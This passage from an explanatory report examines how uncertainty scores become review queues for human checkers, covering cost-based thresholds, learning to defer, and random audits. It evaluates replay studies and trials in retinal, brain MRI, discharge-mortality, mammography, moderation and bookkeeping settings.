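The comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The existing methods mostly rank the least confident predictions first, but a prediction with a confidence below 90% cannot count as a confident error. This is probably why a model trained to predict failures in general ranked none of the census data's confident errors in its top fifth. A rule fitted to confident errors can learn to prioritise predictions just above 90%, where confident errors are likely to be most common. A version of the new method that used only confidence and related measures found 80% of the confident errors on the three best data sets, compared with 72% for the full method.

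On the census data, a single cluster held 74% of the confident errors. Its inputs were close to the training data (0.95 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1), and its predictions barely changed when Cenacchi and colleagues blended the inputs with their neighbours. A score that flags unfamiliar or unstable inputs would therefore have missed most of the confident errors.

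## How does an uncertainty score become a queue for reviewers?

An operator needs a rule that turns uncertainty scores into a list of cases for people to check. As the clinic example showed, choosing a fixed number of cases depends only on how the scores rank them, while a threshold based on costs also requires the scores to be calibrated.

### A fixed number of reviews

If all the cases arrive together, as in the clinic, the system sorts them by u(x) and sends reviewers as many from the top as they can check.

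Many systems have to decide whether to send a case to review as soon as it arrives. The operator sets a cut-off from past scores, such as the score that a fifth of last month's scans exceeded, so the number of reviews varies with the cases. If the share of scans above the cut-off doubles, so does the number sent to the specialist, who has no more time than before. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) describes this problem on social platforms, where both the number of posts and the capacity to review them change over time. A backlog also delays the verdicts that the model is supposed to learn from. The operator can raise the cut-off when the queue grows and lower it when it shrinks, which again requires only that the scores rank the cases well.

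### A threshold derived from costs

Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong label and c to a rejected case. If the most likely label has probability p̂, the expected penalty for accepting it is 1 − p̂, so the system should reject the case when 1 − p̂ is greater than c. With c = 0.2, it accepts only labels with a probability of at least 80%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rejection penalty as c(x), which lets it vary between cases, for example because some scans take longer to read.

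In a review queue, the person may also fail to correct the error. Let r be the cost of a review, L the cost of a missed error, and q the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong label. Accepting the model's label costs u(x)L on average. Sending it to review costs r, plus u(x)(1 − q)L for the errors that the reviewer leaves in place. Review is therefore worthwhile when

$$u(x)\,q\,L > r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u(x) > \frac{r}{qL}$$

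With L = 1 and q = 1, this is Chow's rule with c = r.

Suppose the clinic assigns a loss of 1 to each review and 60 to each missed error, and the specialist corrects 90% of the wrong labels she sees. The threshold for review is then 1/(0.9 × 60), or 1.85%. Under Model B, the safer 800 scans have an estimated 2.5% chance of error, so the clinic reviews them along with the 200 doubtful ones. It would leave those 800 out if it used Model C, which puts their chance of error at 1.25%.

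| Model | Scans reviewed | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 1,600 |
| B | 1,000 | 10 | 1,600 |
| C | 200 | 28 | 1,880 |

Model A's scores cannot rank the scans, but it does as well as B because every scan is worth reviewing at these costs. The clinic can also use the calculation to check whether its review budget is too small. If the specialist has time for only 200 scans, reviewing one more scan scored at 2.5% would cost 1 and prevent an expected loss of 0.025 × 0.9 × 60 = 1.35.

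Under a cost rule, an error in a probability estimate does harm only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability of a label is 0.88 or 0.96.

Experiments by Vasilyev and colleagues show that better loss estimates can lower the total cost, but don't always. Their system accepted a prediction if its estimated loss was at most c, and otherwise sent the case to an expert at a cost of c. On a data set called Energy, with c = 1 and a simple linear model making the predictions, estimating the loss with a random forest instead of a linear model lowered the total cost from 1.46 to 0.85 per case. Sending every case to the expert would have cost 1, which is less than the cost with the linear loss estimates. On the CIFAR-10 photographs,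 with c = 0.2 and the same image classifier, loss estimates with an average error of 1.48 led to a lower cost (0.17) than estimates with an average error of 0.48 (0.22).

An operator with enough labelled cases does not have to rely on the stated probabilities. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. The paper describes an alternative that chooses the thresholds by minimising total cost on the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases a model detects against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. A clinic that tested thresholds for Model C this way would find that one below 1.25% works best, and C would then do as well as B.

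### Accept, review or reject

With two possible labels, a rule based on penalties for errors and reviews produces two thresholds. Let p be the probability that an eye is diseased. If both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1 and a review carries a penalty of 0.2, Chow's rule labels the eye healthy when p is below 0.2 and diseased when p is above 0.8, and sends cases in between to a person.

The band of reviewed cases moves if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a missed disease costs 60, a false alarm costs 5, a review costs 1 and the reviewer is always right. If p is the chance of disease, labelling an eye healthy has an expected cost of 60p, and labelling it diseased has an expected cost of 5(1 − p). Review is better than either label when p is between 1/60, or 1.7%, and 80%. It is most valuable when p is 7.7%, because both labels then have an expected cost of 4.6, and a review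 saves 3.6 after its own cost. The most ambiguous scan, with a 50% chance of disease, should also go to review, but this saves only 1.5, because labelling the eye diseased without a review would have an expected cost of 2.5.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show how to choose the two thresholds when reviewers can handle at most B cases. For each pair of thresholds, they add up three quantities:

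- the reviews, which are the cases between the thresholds;
- the expected false alarms, which are the sum of 1 − p over cases above the upper threshold;
- the expected misses, which are the sum of p over cases below the lower threshold.

They discard pairs that need more than B reviews and keep the best of the rest.

Which cases reviewers should get depends on the goal. If the goal is to make as many correct decisions as possible, they should get the cases closest to 50%, because reviewing a case with predicted probability p of being positive prevents an expected min(p, 1 − p) errors. Another common goal is to maximise F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that the system flags. The range of probabilities to review for F1 is usually not centred on 50%, because the cut-off that maximises F1 equals half the F1 achieved and so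 cannot exceed 0.5.

The main objective in the paper's formulas is less suitable. It counts the expected true positives, whether the system or a reviewer labels them, so it does not depend on the upper threshold. A system that labelled every case positive would get the highest possible score without any reviews. One of the other objectives that Muric and Minton mention, such as total correct decisions or F1, would suit an operator better.

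In simulations with 10,000 cases whose scores clustered near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of the cases was enough to reach an F1 of about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less. Muric and Minton also applied the method to a working system that decides whether two database records refer to the same thing. They calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of the pairs reviewed. But they had no true answers for these pairs, so they computed the F1 from the system's own probabilities, which they assumed were calibrated. They also assumed throughout that reviewers made no mistakes. If the probabilities were overconfident or the reviewers made mistakes, the real F1 would be lower, and the calculation would not show this.

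Another way to set the thresholds is to limit the error rate among automated decisions. In *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, Atri (2026) applied this to a model that judges whether a contract clause is sufficient evidence that a company complies with a rule. Atri tuned the thresholds on validation data to automate as many decisions as possible with at most 2% of them wrong, and the system automated 96–98%. That limit gives little protection here because only about 0.6% of the examples were positive, so a system that labelled every clause insufficient would meet it with no reviews and miss every sufficient clause. Separate limits for false alarms and misses would prevent this.

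### Sending the cases that people do better

The calculations so far give the reviewer the same chance of correcting an error in every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption in an approach they called learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even less accurate on these, the system should keep the model's label even though the model is uncertain. They proved that rejection at a fixed cost is the special case of learning to defer in which the person has the same loss on every example.

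Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises errors when any number of cases can be reviewed. The system should defer when the probability of the model's top label is no higher than the expert's chance of being right, which is when u(x) is at least the expert's expected error, e(x). Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that when the number of reviews is capped, the best rule ranks cases by u(x) − e(x) and sends the highest-ranked to the expert, as long as the difference is positive.

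Suppose the model has a 40% chance of mislabelling a badly blurred scan, and the specialist has a 35% chance because she can't see much in it either. On a sharp scan of a rare condition, the model's chance of error is 15% and hers is 2%. Sending her the blurred scan prevents 0.05 errors on average, and sending her the sharp one prevents 0.13. A clinic with time for one review should send the sharp scan, although the model is much less uncertain about it.

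This difference also allows for reviewers who replace right labels with wrong ones. If a reviewer does so with probability s, the expected number of errors that a review prevents is

$$u(x) - e(x) = u(x)\,q - (1-u(x))\,s$$

and a review is worth its cost when this number times L exceeds r. In the clinic with a missed-error cost of 60, an s of just 1% raises the threshold from 1.85% to 2.9%. Model B's 800 safer scans then fall below it, because the specialist would spoil too many of the right labels. How often real reviewers correct or spoil labels is a matter for measurement, and a small difference can decide whether most of a queue is worthwhile.

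Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested such a division of labour on retinal photographs that several doctors had graded. They estimated the doctors' error and the algorithm's error on each photograph, and gave the algorithm those on which it had the greatest advantage. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone, about 4% for the algorithm alone and about 3.5% for the best division. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs. Part of the improvement came from using the doctors' freed time to have more of them grade the remaining photographs. The 3.5% may also be slightly too low, because they tried many divisions and reported the best.

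### Training a model to defer

Raghu and colleagues estimated the two error rates separately from the labelling model. Mozannar and Sontag train one network to do both jobs by adding "defer" to its list of possible labels. If the true label is y and the expert's label is m, the loss on a training example is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_{\mathrm{defer}}(x)$$

where p_y(x) and p_defer(x) are the shares of probability that the network gives to the true label and to deferring. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and the network learns the label in the ordinary way. When the expert was right, training rewards both the true label and deferral.

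With enough data and a flexible network, each label's share becomes proportional to its true probability, and the share for deferral becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being right. Suppose a scan has a 70% chance of being healthy and a 30% chance of being diseased, and the expert is right on 80% of such scans. Dividing each number by the total of 1.8 gives shares of 0.39 for healthy, 0.17 for diseased and 0.44 for deferral. The network defers to the expert because deferral has the largest share.

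Joint training is useful when the model is too simple to handle every case well, because the model can concentrate on the cases that people get wrong. Okati and colleagues proved that the best model for full automation is usually not the best one once people take some of the cases. Their method assigns people the training examples on which they most outperform the current model, retrains the model on the rest, and repeats.

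The early loss functions for this approach lack a property called realizable H-consistency, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which extends the approach to several experts. Minimising those losses may not find a combination of classifier and deferral rule that makes no errors, even if the chosen family of models contains one.

Data are a more basic obstacle, because training requires the expert's decisions on cases with known answers, including cases the expert would not normally see. For a new case, neither the true answer nor the reviewer's decision is available. Okati and colleagues therefore train another model to predict which cases would ideally go to the reviewer, and that model has the same weaknesses as any other error predictor.

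A system can also use the model's probabilities after the review. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, multiply the model's calibrated probability for each label by the chance that the person would have given the answer they did if that label were true, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose the specialist marks 90% of diseased eyes and 10% of healthy ones as diseased. If she marks a scan as diseased and the model had given disease a 40% chance, the combined probability of disease is 86%. If the model had given it 5%, the combined probability is 32%, and the label stays "healthy".

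On the CIFAR-10 photographs, this combination had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 4.62% for people and 6.10% for the model. The method assumes that, for a given true label, the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's probabilities. This assumption may not hold in a review queue, where people see mostly the hard cases, so the clinic should measure the specialist's error rates on queued scans.

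### Which errors are worth a reviewer's time?

Reviews also differ in how long they take and how much harm they can prevent. When reviewers' time is fixed, a natural approach is to rank cases by u × q × L / r, the expected harm prevented per unit of review cost. For example, if q and L are the same for all cases, a case with a 20% chance of error that takes two minutes to check should come before one with a 50% chance that takes ten. Under the cost rule, a case goes to review when this ratio exceeds 1.

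When the ranking depends on more than u(x), calibration matters again, even with a fixed budget. Suppose one case has a 10% chance of an error that would cause a loss of 10, and another has a 40% chance of an error that would cause a loss of 2. The expected losses are 1 and 0.8, so the first case should be reviewed first. If the model outputs the squares of the true probabilities, 1% and 16%, it still ranks the cases correctly by chance of error, but the expected losses become 0.1 and 0.32, which reverses the review order. Halving every probability, as Model C does, would leave the review order unchanged.

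*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of ranking to answers from language-model assistants. The test set contained 720 answers based on financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong. The team created the wrong answers from correct facts by changing a number, reversing a direction, adding an unsupported statement, overstating the scope of a claim or drawing the wrong conclusion. A review budget of 20% allowed 144 reviews.

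Ranking by the estimated risk of error and ranking by review value found almost the same number of wrong answers, but the second found more that could be repaired. The rankings left 60.5% and 60.0% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and 60% is the minimum because there were only 144 reviews for 360 errors. Fixed rules then repaired the selected answers wherever the evidence determined a correction. They repaired about 43 errors under the risk ranking and about 102 under the review-value ranking, which left 88.1% and 71.6% of the wrong answers uncorrected.

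The result depends heavily on how Park and colleagues built the test. They set the chance of repair for each type of error by hand, at 1.00 for a changed number and 0.09 for an overstated scope, and their repair rules also never repaired an overstated scope. The test involved no human reviewers. A reviewer who can't repair an answer but stops it from reaching the user would get no credit under the measure, though this would often be the sensible response to an overstated claim.

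The advantage also shrinks or disappears under other assumptions. With a stronger estimate of risk, the share of wrong answers left after repair was 76.7% for the risk ranking and 66.7% for review value. When Park and colleagues added 0.2 to both of the numbers behind each repair chance, review value did slightly worse than the risk ranking (88.8% against 88.1%). When they weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, review value left more harm than the risk ranking did (66.8% against 54.9%), because it ranked easily repaired errors above serious ones. The test supports the point that two queues with the same number of errors can differ in value, but an operator would have to measure repair rates with real reviewers before using such a score.

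### Why some low-uncertainty cases need review

When people review only the highest-scoring cases, the operator learns nothing from their reviews about errors among the rest. In the content moderation system that Lykouris describes, people review only the posts that an algorithm selects, so the other posts never receive a human label. In Park and colleagues' test, the review-value queue left out every answer with an overstated scope, so an operator who relied on that queue would never learn that the assistant made such errors.

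This selection also distorts any later test of the score. If the clinic judged Model B only by the 200 scans the specialist reviewed, the AUROC would be 0.5, compared with 0.83 on the full set, because all 200 scans have the same score, 40%. Retraining the error predictor on the reviewed scans alone would also be risky, because none of its examples would come from the part of the data where confident errors occur.

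The remedy is to review a random sample of the cases below the cut-off. If the clinic checks 100 of its 800 unreviewed scans, it can count each one eight times to represent all 800. Combining these with the 200 reviewed scans gives estimates of the AUROC, the calibration and the number of missed errors that are right on average. The operator can sample some groups at a higher rate, such as scans from a new clinic, as long as every scan has some chance of selection and each sampled scan is weighted by the inverse of that chance.

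Randomly checking cases below the cut-off can catch errors that the queue misses. In the earlier example of a new camera, the model mislabelled 40 out of 100 scans while giving each a 2% chance of error. If those 100 scans were among the 800 below the cut-off, a random sample of 100 would include about 12 of them, with about five errors. The model's estimates imply less than one error among those 12 scans, so finding five would be a clear warning.

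Small calibration errors take much longer to detect. If a random sample of 100 scans contains no errors, the true error rate below the cut-off could still be as high as 3%. The clinic would need to check roughly 600 to 800 scans to distinguish Model C's stated error rate of 1.25% from its true rate of 2.5%, and collecting that many might take several months.

These checks take time the specialist could spend on more doubtful scans. If she set aside 20 of her 200 reviews under Model B for random scans, and recognised every error she saw, she would find 72 errors among the 180 doubtful scans and on average fewer than one among the 20 random ones. The clinic would catch about seven fewer errors per 1,000 scans, but it would know whether its scores still work.

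## How many errors has routing to reviewers caught?

Most studies of review queues simulate routing on cases that already have answers. Researchers work out which cases a score would have sent to a person and count the wrong outputs among them. Nobody reviews these cases, so an error counts as caught if a person would have had a chance to correct it. A few studies, mostly in breast screening, have followed people who used such scores in their daily work.

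Replay papers usually give the error rate among the automated cases and leave readers to work out how many errors the queue caught. If the model is wrong on a share r of all cases and on a share r_c of the automated ones, and c is the automated share, then

$$\text{share of errors caught} = 1 - \frac{c\,r_c}{r}$$

For the clinic's Model B, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.025/0.10, or 80%.

### Retinal photographs

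Leibig and colleagues simulated referral on 53,576 retinal photographs that clinicians had graded for diabetic eye disease. They ranked the photographs by how much the network's predictions varied across dropout runs. When they removed the most uncertain 20%, the network labelled at least 90% of the rest correctly, compared with about 87% when they removed 20% at random. Sending the most uncertain 20% to reviewers would therefore have caught about 38% of the errors, or roughly 2,700 of 7,000. The network had already labelled three-quarters of those photographs correctly.

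No specialist took part, but if specialists had corrected every error sent to them, the overall error rate would have fallen from 13% to 8%. Sorting cases by the network's ordinary output probability did not improve results consistently, which was one of the paper's arguments for dropout.

Leibig and colleagues also reported an AUC that measures how well the network separates diseased eyes from healthy ones, whereas the AUROC used so far measures how well wrong labels are separated from right ones. For detecting any degree of disease, this AUC rose from 0.889 with no referral to 0.908 with 20% referred and 0.918 with 30%. On a separate set of 1,200 photographs, it rose from 0.936 to 0.956 and 0.968 at the same referral rates. A second network was better at detecting moderate or worse disease before referral but gained less from it. With 30% referred, its AUC on that task rose from 0.947 to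 0.956, while the first network's rose from 0.927 to 0.956.

With up to 20% of photographs referred, the networks met the British screening standard of 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes detected) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy eyes cleared) in several tests. But these results cover only the photographs that were not referred. A screening programme has to meet the standard for all its patients, so its results would also depend on how well specialists read the difficult photographs referred to them.

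*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band and colleagues, 2021) added photographs from India so that researchers could test referral on patients from another country. Its referrals were also simulated.

### Brain scans

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, simulated referrals on brain MRI images. Sharma trained two types of network, five times each, to sort images into one of three kinds of tumour or "no tumour". Sharma then ran every test image through each network 20 times with dropout and used the entropy of the average prediction as the uncertainty.

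On 1,112 test images, both types were right about 96% of the time, which leaves about 41 errors. Deferring the most uncertain 5% raised the accuracy on the rest to 98%. Reviewing those 56 images would have caught about 20 errors, or half of them, and left about 21, although no radiologist took part. Reviewing 56 random images would have caught two.

The average hides large differences between training runs. One type of network had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.7% in all five runs, but its area under the risk-coverage curve ranged from 0.0027 to 0.0204. A hospital that trained the network once could have got a value at either end of that range, and could not have told which from the accuracy.

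Sharma also describes two early failures. The first version had an extra output trained to predict confidence, but that output soon gave almost the same value for right and wrong predictions, much like Model A. The first version also reached 98.9% accuracy because near-identical images appeared in both the training and test sets. About a third of the 7,200 images in the public data set were redundant copies. Sharma then kept similar images on the same side of the split, which lowered the accuracy to 96%.

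The data set does not identify patients, so different slices from one patient's scan may still be on both sides of the data split. Sharma acknowledges that this could make the deferral results look better than they would be for new patients. Three-quarters of the images show a tumour, a much higher share than most hospitals would see.

### Deaths after discharge

In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied predictions from the summaries doctors write when patients leave hospital. One task was to predict which patients would die within seven days of discharge, which happened after 0.88% of about 323,000 stays at one American medical centre. Their method, also called CURA, adds two penalties to a language model's training. One discourages confidence in wrong predictions, and the other pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the death rate among the 200 most similar patients.

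CURA had a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve (0.002) than ordinary training (0.008) or an ensemble (0.007). Wang and colleagues also plotted how many deaths each method would have missed per 1,000 automated patients, and CURA missed fewer than the others at most automated shares. The replay involved no clinicians and assumed that no deaths would be missed among patients in the review queue.

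Rare outcomes make such figures look better than they are. A system that predicted survival for everyone and picked patients for review at random would have an area of about 0.009, close to the 0.008 of ordinary training. On another task, predicting which patients would spend more than a day in intensive care, an equivalent system would score 0.025. Both CURA (0.040) and ordinary training (0.064) did worse.

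The probabilities also need correction before anyone uses them with a cost threshold. CURA's Brier score for deaths within seven days was 0.015, worse than the 0.009 that a constant forecast of 0.88% would have scored. The predicted risks are probably too high, because training gave extra weight to the rare deaths.

Wang and colleagues used a second safety measure, the share of patients who died after the model gave them both an uncertainty and a risk below 0.1. CURA had the lowest share on four of five tasks. The uncertainty is the entropy in bits, which is below 0.1 only if the predicted risk is under about 1.3% or over 98.7%. The condition on risk therefore excludes only patients with a very high predicted risk of death. For nearly everyone else, the uncertainty rises with the predicted risk, so the queue consists mostly of patients at highest risk.

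### Replays that include doctors' mistakes

A replay can include reviewers' mistakes if it uses decisions that doctors have already made. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) did this in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, is a form of learning to defer. It uses past cases to learn when to accept a diagnostic model's result and when to follow the clinicians, based on the model's score.

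On breast-screening records from Britain, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each examination and further review settles disagreements. It missed cancers at the same rate and would have reduced clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it cut false alarms by 5–15% with three of five commercial models, again without missing more cases.

These results include the doctors' own errors, so they are more realistic than a replay that assumes perfect reviewers. But the doctors made their decisions during ordinary work, and they might perform differently on a queue of only the cases CoDoC passed to them.

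### What a breast-screening score measures

Several screening programmes have used AI scores while radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays), not just in replays. These scores estimate the chance of cancer, not the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives one examination a 2% chance of cancer and another a 95% chance. If it labelled the first "normal" and the second "cancer", its chances of error would be 2% and 5%. A queue based on the model's uncertainty would give both a low priority, although a radiologist should look at the second.

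The programmes described here leave the final decision to radiologists, so extra attention to high-scoring examinations can catch the radiologists' errors. If a radiologist is about to call an examination normal, the chance of cancer is also the chance that this decision is wrong, so it makes sense to send high-scoring examinations to more readers. But a good result does not show that a model's scores can be used to identify its own mistakes, and the scores do not directly indicate false alarms.

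### The MASAI trial

MASAI is a Swedish randomised trial that used a score from 1 to 10 to decide how many radiologists read each examination. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

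Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

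| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. We would expect about that reduction if 12% of women had two readings and the rest had one, instead of every woman having two.

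Interval cancers include both cancers that readers missed at screening and cancers that no reader could have seen. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an 18% increase, was just within that limit. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the lighter workload did not raise interval cancers by more than 20%, but it does not establish that they fell.

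Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points, mostly because radiologists found more cancers at screening, about 340 in the AI group and 260 in the other. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. If the rate of interval cancers had not changed, finding 340 would still have raised sensitivity to about 78.5%.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the effect on overdiagnosis and breast cancer deaths is unknown because the trial measured neither. This caution seems justified, because earlier treatment might cure a small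 cancer that has not spread, or the cancer might never have caused symptoms. If the extra cancers were all dangerous ones found earlier, later screening rounds should find fewer dangerous cancers.

The score was also much worse at identifying the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software on Norwegian screening data. The version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening a score of 10, but only 45.0% of interval cancers. With a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the examinations that preceded those interval cancers would have had only one reader.

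Extra readers would not have caught all the interval cancers either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 of the women (31.1%) and nothing abnormal in the rest. If the share were similar in MASAI, only about 25 of the 82 interval cancers in its AI group would have been visible at screening.

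MASAI also can't separate the effect of routing from that of the software's other help. Radiologists in the AI group received help detecting cancers as well as a score, and the extra detections may be due more to that help than to the number of readers. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, adds that the trial covered one country and one screening round, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

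### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. Each examination was still read by two of the 119 participating radiologists. The software marked about 57% of examinations as "normal" and selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a safety net. If a radiologist using the software judged one of these suspicious examinations to be normal, an alert pointed to the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

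The safety net comes closest to an error queue because it appears only when a radiologist and the software disagree. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw alerts for 2,233 (0.9%) and changed their decision for 1,077. These changes led to 541 further examinations and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be a slight overstatement because the second radiologist might have noticed some of them.

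The remaining errors are harder to count. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the software had marked as normal. These were 1.6% of all the cancers found, and they would have been missed if radiologists had stopped reading such examinations. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will appear only as interval cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues left to a follow-up after two to three years.

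After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. These comparisons are weaker than MASAI's because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it mainly for examinations marked as normal and switched to another program for the rest.

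The adjustment matters most for the callback rate. Before adjustment, the rate was higher in the AI group (44.5 compared with 38.4 per 1,000), and after adjustment it was slightly lower. Eisemann and colleagues tested their adjustment in a simulation and with several alternative methods, which gave similar results. But a conclusion that reverses with the adjustment needs support from a randomised trial. Among the first 80,033 women in the MASAI trial, the callback rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

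Other programmes use the score after radiologists have given their opinions. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the ScreenTrustCAD study sent examinations above a fixed score to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had not selected them. The trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* invited women whose scores were in the top 6.9% even though radiologists had judged their mammograms negative. It then randomly assigned them to an extra MRI scan or none. Both studies use the score to estimate the chance that the radiologists were wrong.

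### Online comments

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan and colleagues (2021) compared two ways to choose which comments moderators check for toxicity when they can't check them all. A common strategy is to send moderators the comments that a model gives the highest toxicity scores. The researchers found that sending the comments the model was most uncertain about consistently gave better results for the model and moderators together. The comparison was a replay, and the researchers assumed that moderators were always right.

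This fits the earlier rule that, with two labels, reviewing the cases closest to 50% corrects the most errors. On the platform, the model has already acted on its highest scores and is usually right about them. In breast screening, high scores are worth attention because a person makes the decision and may overlook a cancer.

### Accounting records

*Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) tested a learned error predictor on records from a working accounting system. The system suggests a category, vendor and other details for each transaction, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects them. The records cover 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers for 1,184 businesses between December 2025 and June 2026. The bookkeepers corrected 29% of the suggestions and confirmed the rest.

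The predictor estimates the chance that a bookkeeper will confirm a suggestion. It combines many small decision trees and then adjusts their output with isotonic regression. Its inputs include the model's own confidence, how often bookkeepers had confirmed earlier suggestions for the same vendor or category, and how unusual the amount was for that vendor. Sinha and Pandey trained it on four-fifths of the businesses and tested it on the rest. Its AUROC was 0.845, compared with 0.662 for the model's raw confidence and 0.672 for the recalibrated confidence.

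They then replayed a queue that held 20% of the test transactions. The learned predictor left 29.1% of the corrections unreviewed, and raw confidence left 36.3%. In the predictor's queue, 92.5% of the transactions were ones that a bookkeeper had corrected. Together these figures imply that bookkeepers had corrected about 26% of the test transactions. Per 1,000 transactions, the results work out as follows:

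| Order of review | Corrections caught in 200 reviews | Corrections left among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52 | 209 |
| Raw confidence | 166 | 95 |
| Learned predictor | 185 | 76 |
| Ideal | 200 | 61 |

The learned predictor came close to the ideal, which also leaves 61 corrections to be made because there are more errors than reviews. The predictor's advantage over raw confidence is 19 corrections per 1,000 transactions, which is useful but smaller than the gap between the AUROCs might suggest.

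Sinha and Pandey's results suggest that the improvement came more from added information than from better calibration, although they attribute it to calibration. Recalibrating the raw confidence raised its AUROC by only 0.01. The larger gain came with new inputs, such as the vendor's history, which could change how the transactions were ranked.

If the published AUROC and routing results describe the same transactions, a rough calculation suggests that the learned predictor ranks the 800 unreviewed transactions no better than chance. The next 200 reviews would then find only about 19 corrections, compared with 185 in the first 200. One possible reason is that many errors were easy to spot. The predictor's inputs include whether the model suggested a vendor and an account at all, and filling in a blank would probably count as a correction by the bookkeeper.

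The same check gives a strange result for raw confidence. Among the 800 transactions left unreviewed under that method, the model would have been more confident in a corrected suggestion than in a confirmed one in at least 84% of pairs. Either the model was very confident in nearly all of its remaining errors, or the AUROC and the routing figures come from different sets of transactions.

Another weakness is that the study defines an error as any suggestion that a bookkeeper changed. If a bookkeeper confirmed a wrong suggestion, it counts as right, so the true number of remaining errors may be higher than 76. Bookkeepers may also have changed correct suggestions. The only check on a correction was whether a different reviewer later overturned it, and bookkeepers differed greatly in how often their corrections were overturned. Sinha and Pandey also excluded bookkeepers who had never corrected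 anything for a given business, which raises the share of errors in the test.

Sinha and Pandey both work for Docyt, an accounting-software company, so independent replication would be valuable. The training and test businesses come from the same six months, so it is unclear how well the predictor would work on later transactions. The bookkeepers had also reviewed these transactions under the ordinary system, before any routing. Sinha and Pandey have designed a randomised experiment with live routing but deferred it to a separate study because it would change real bookkeepers' workload.

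## Do reviewers correct the cases they are sent?

A review queue reduces errors only if people label its cases more accurately than the model did. Whatever makes a case hard for the model, such as a blurred image, often makes it hard for people too, so reviewers can miss errors in the cases they are sent. Most of the replays in the last section did not account for this, because they assumed that reviewers correct every error they are sent.

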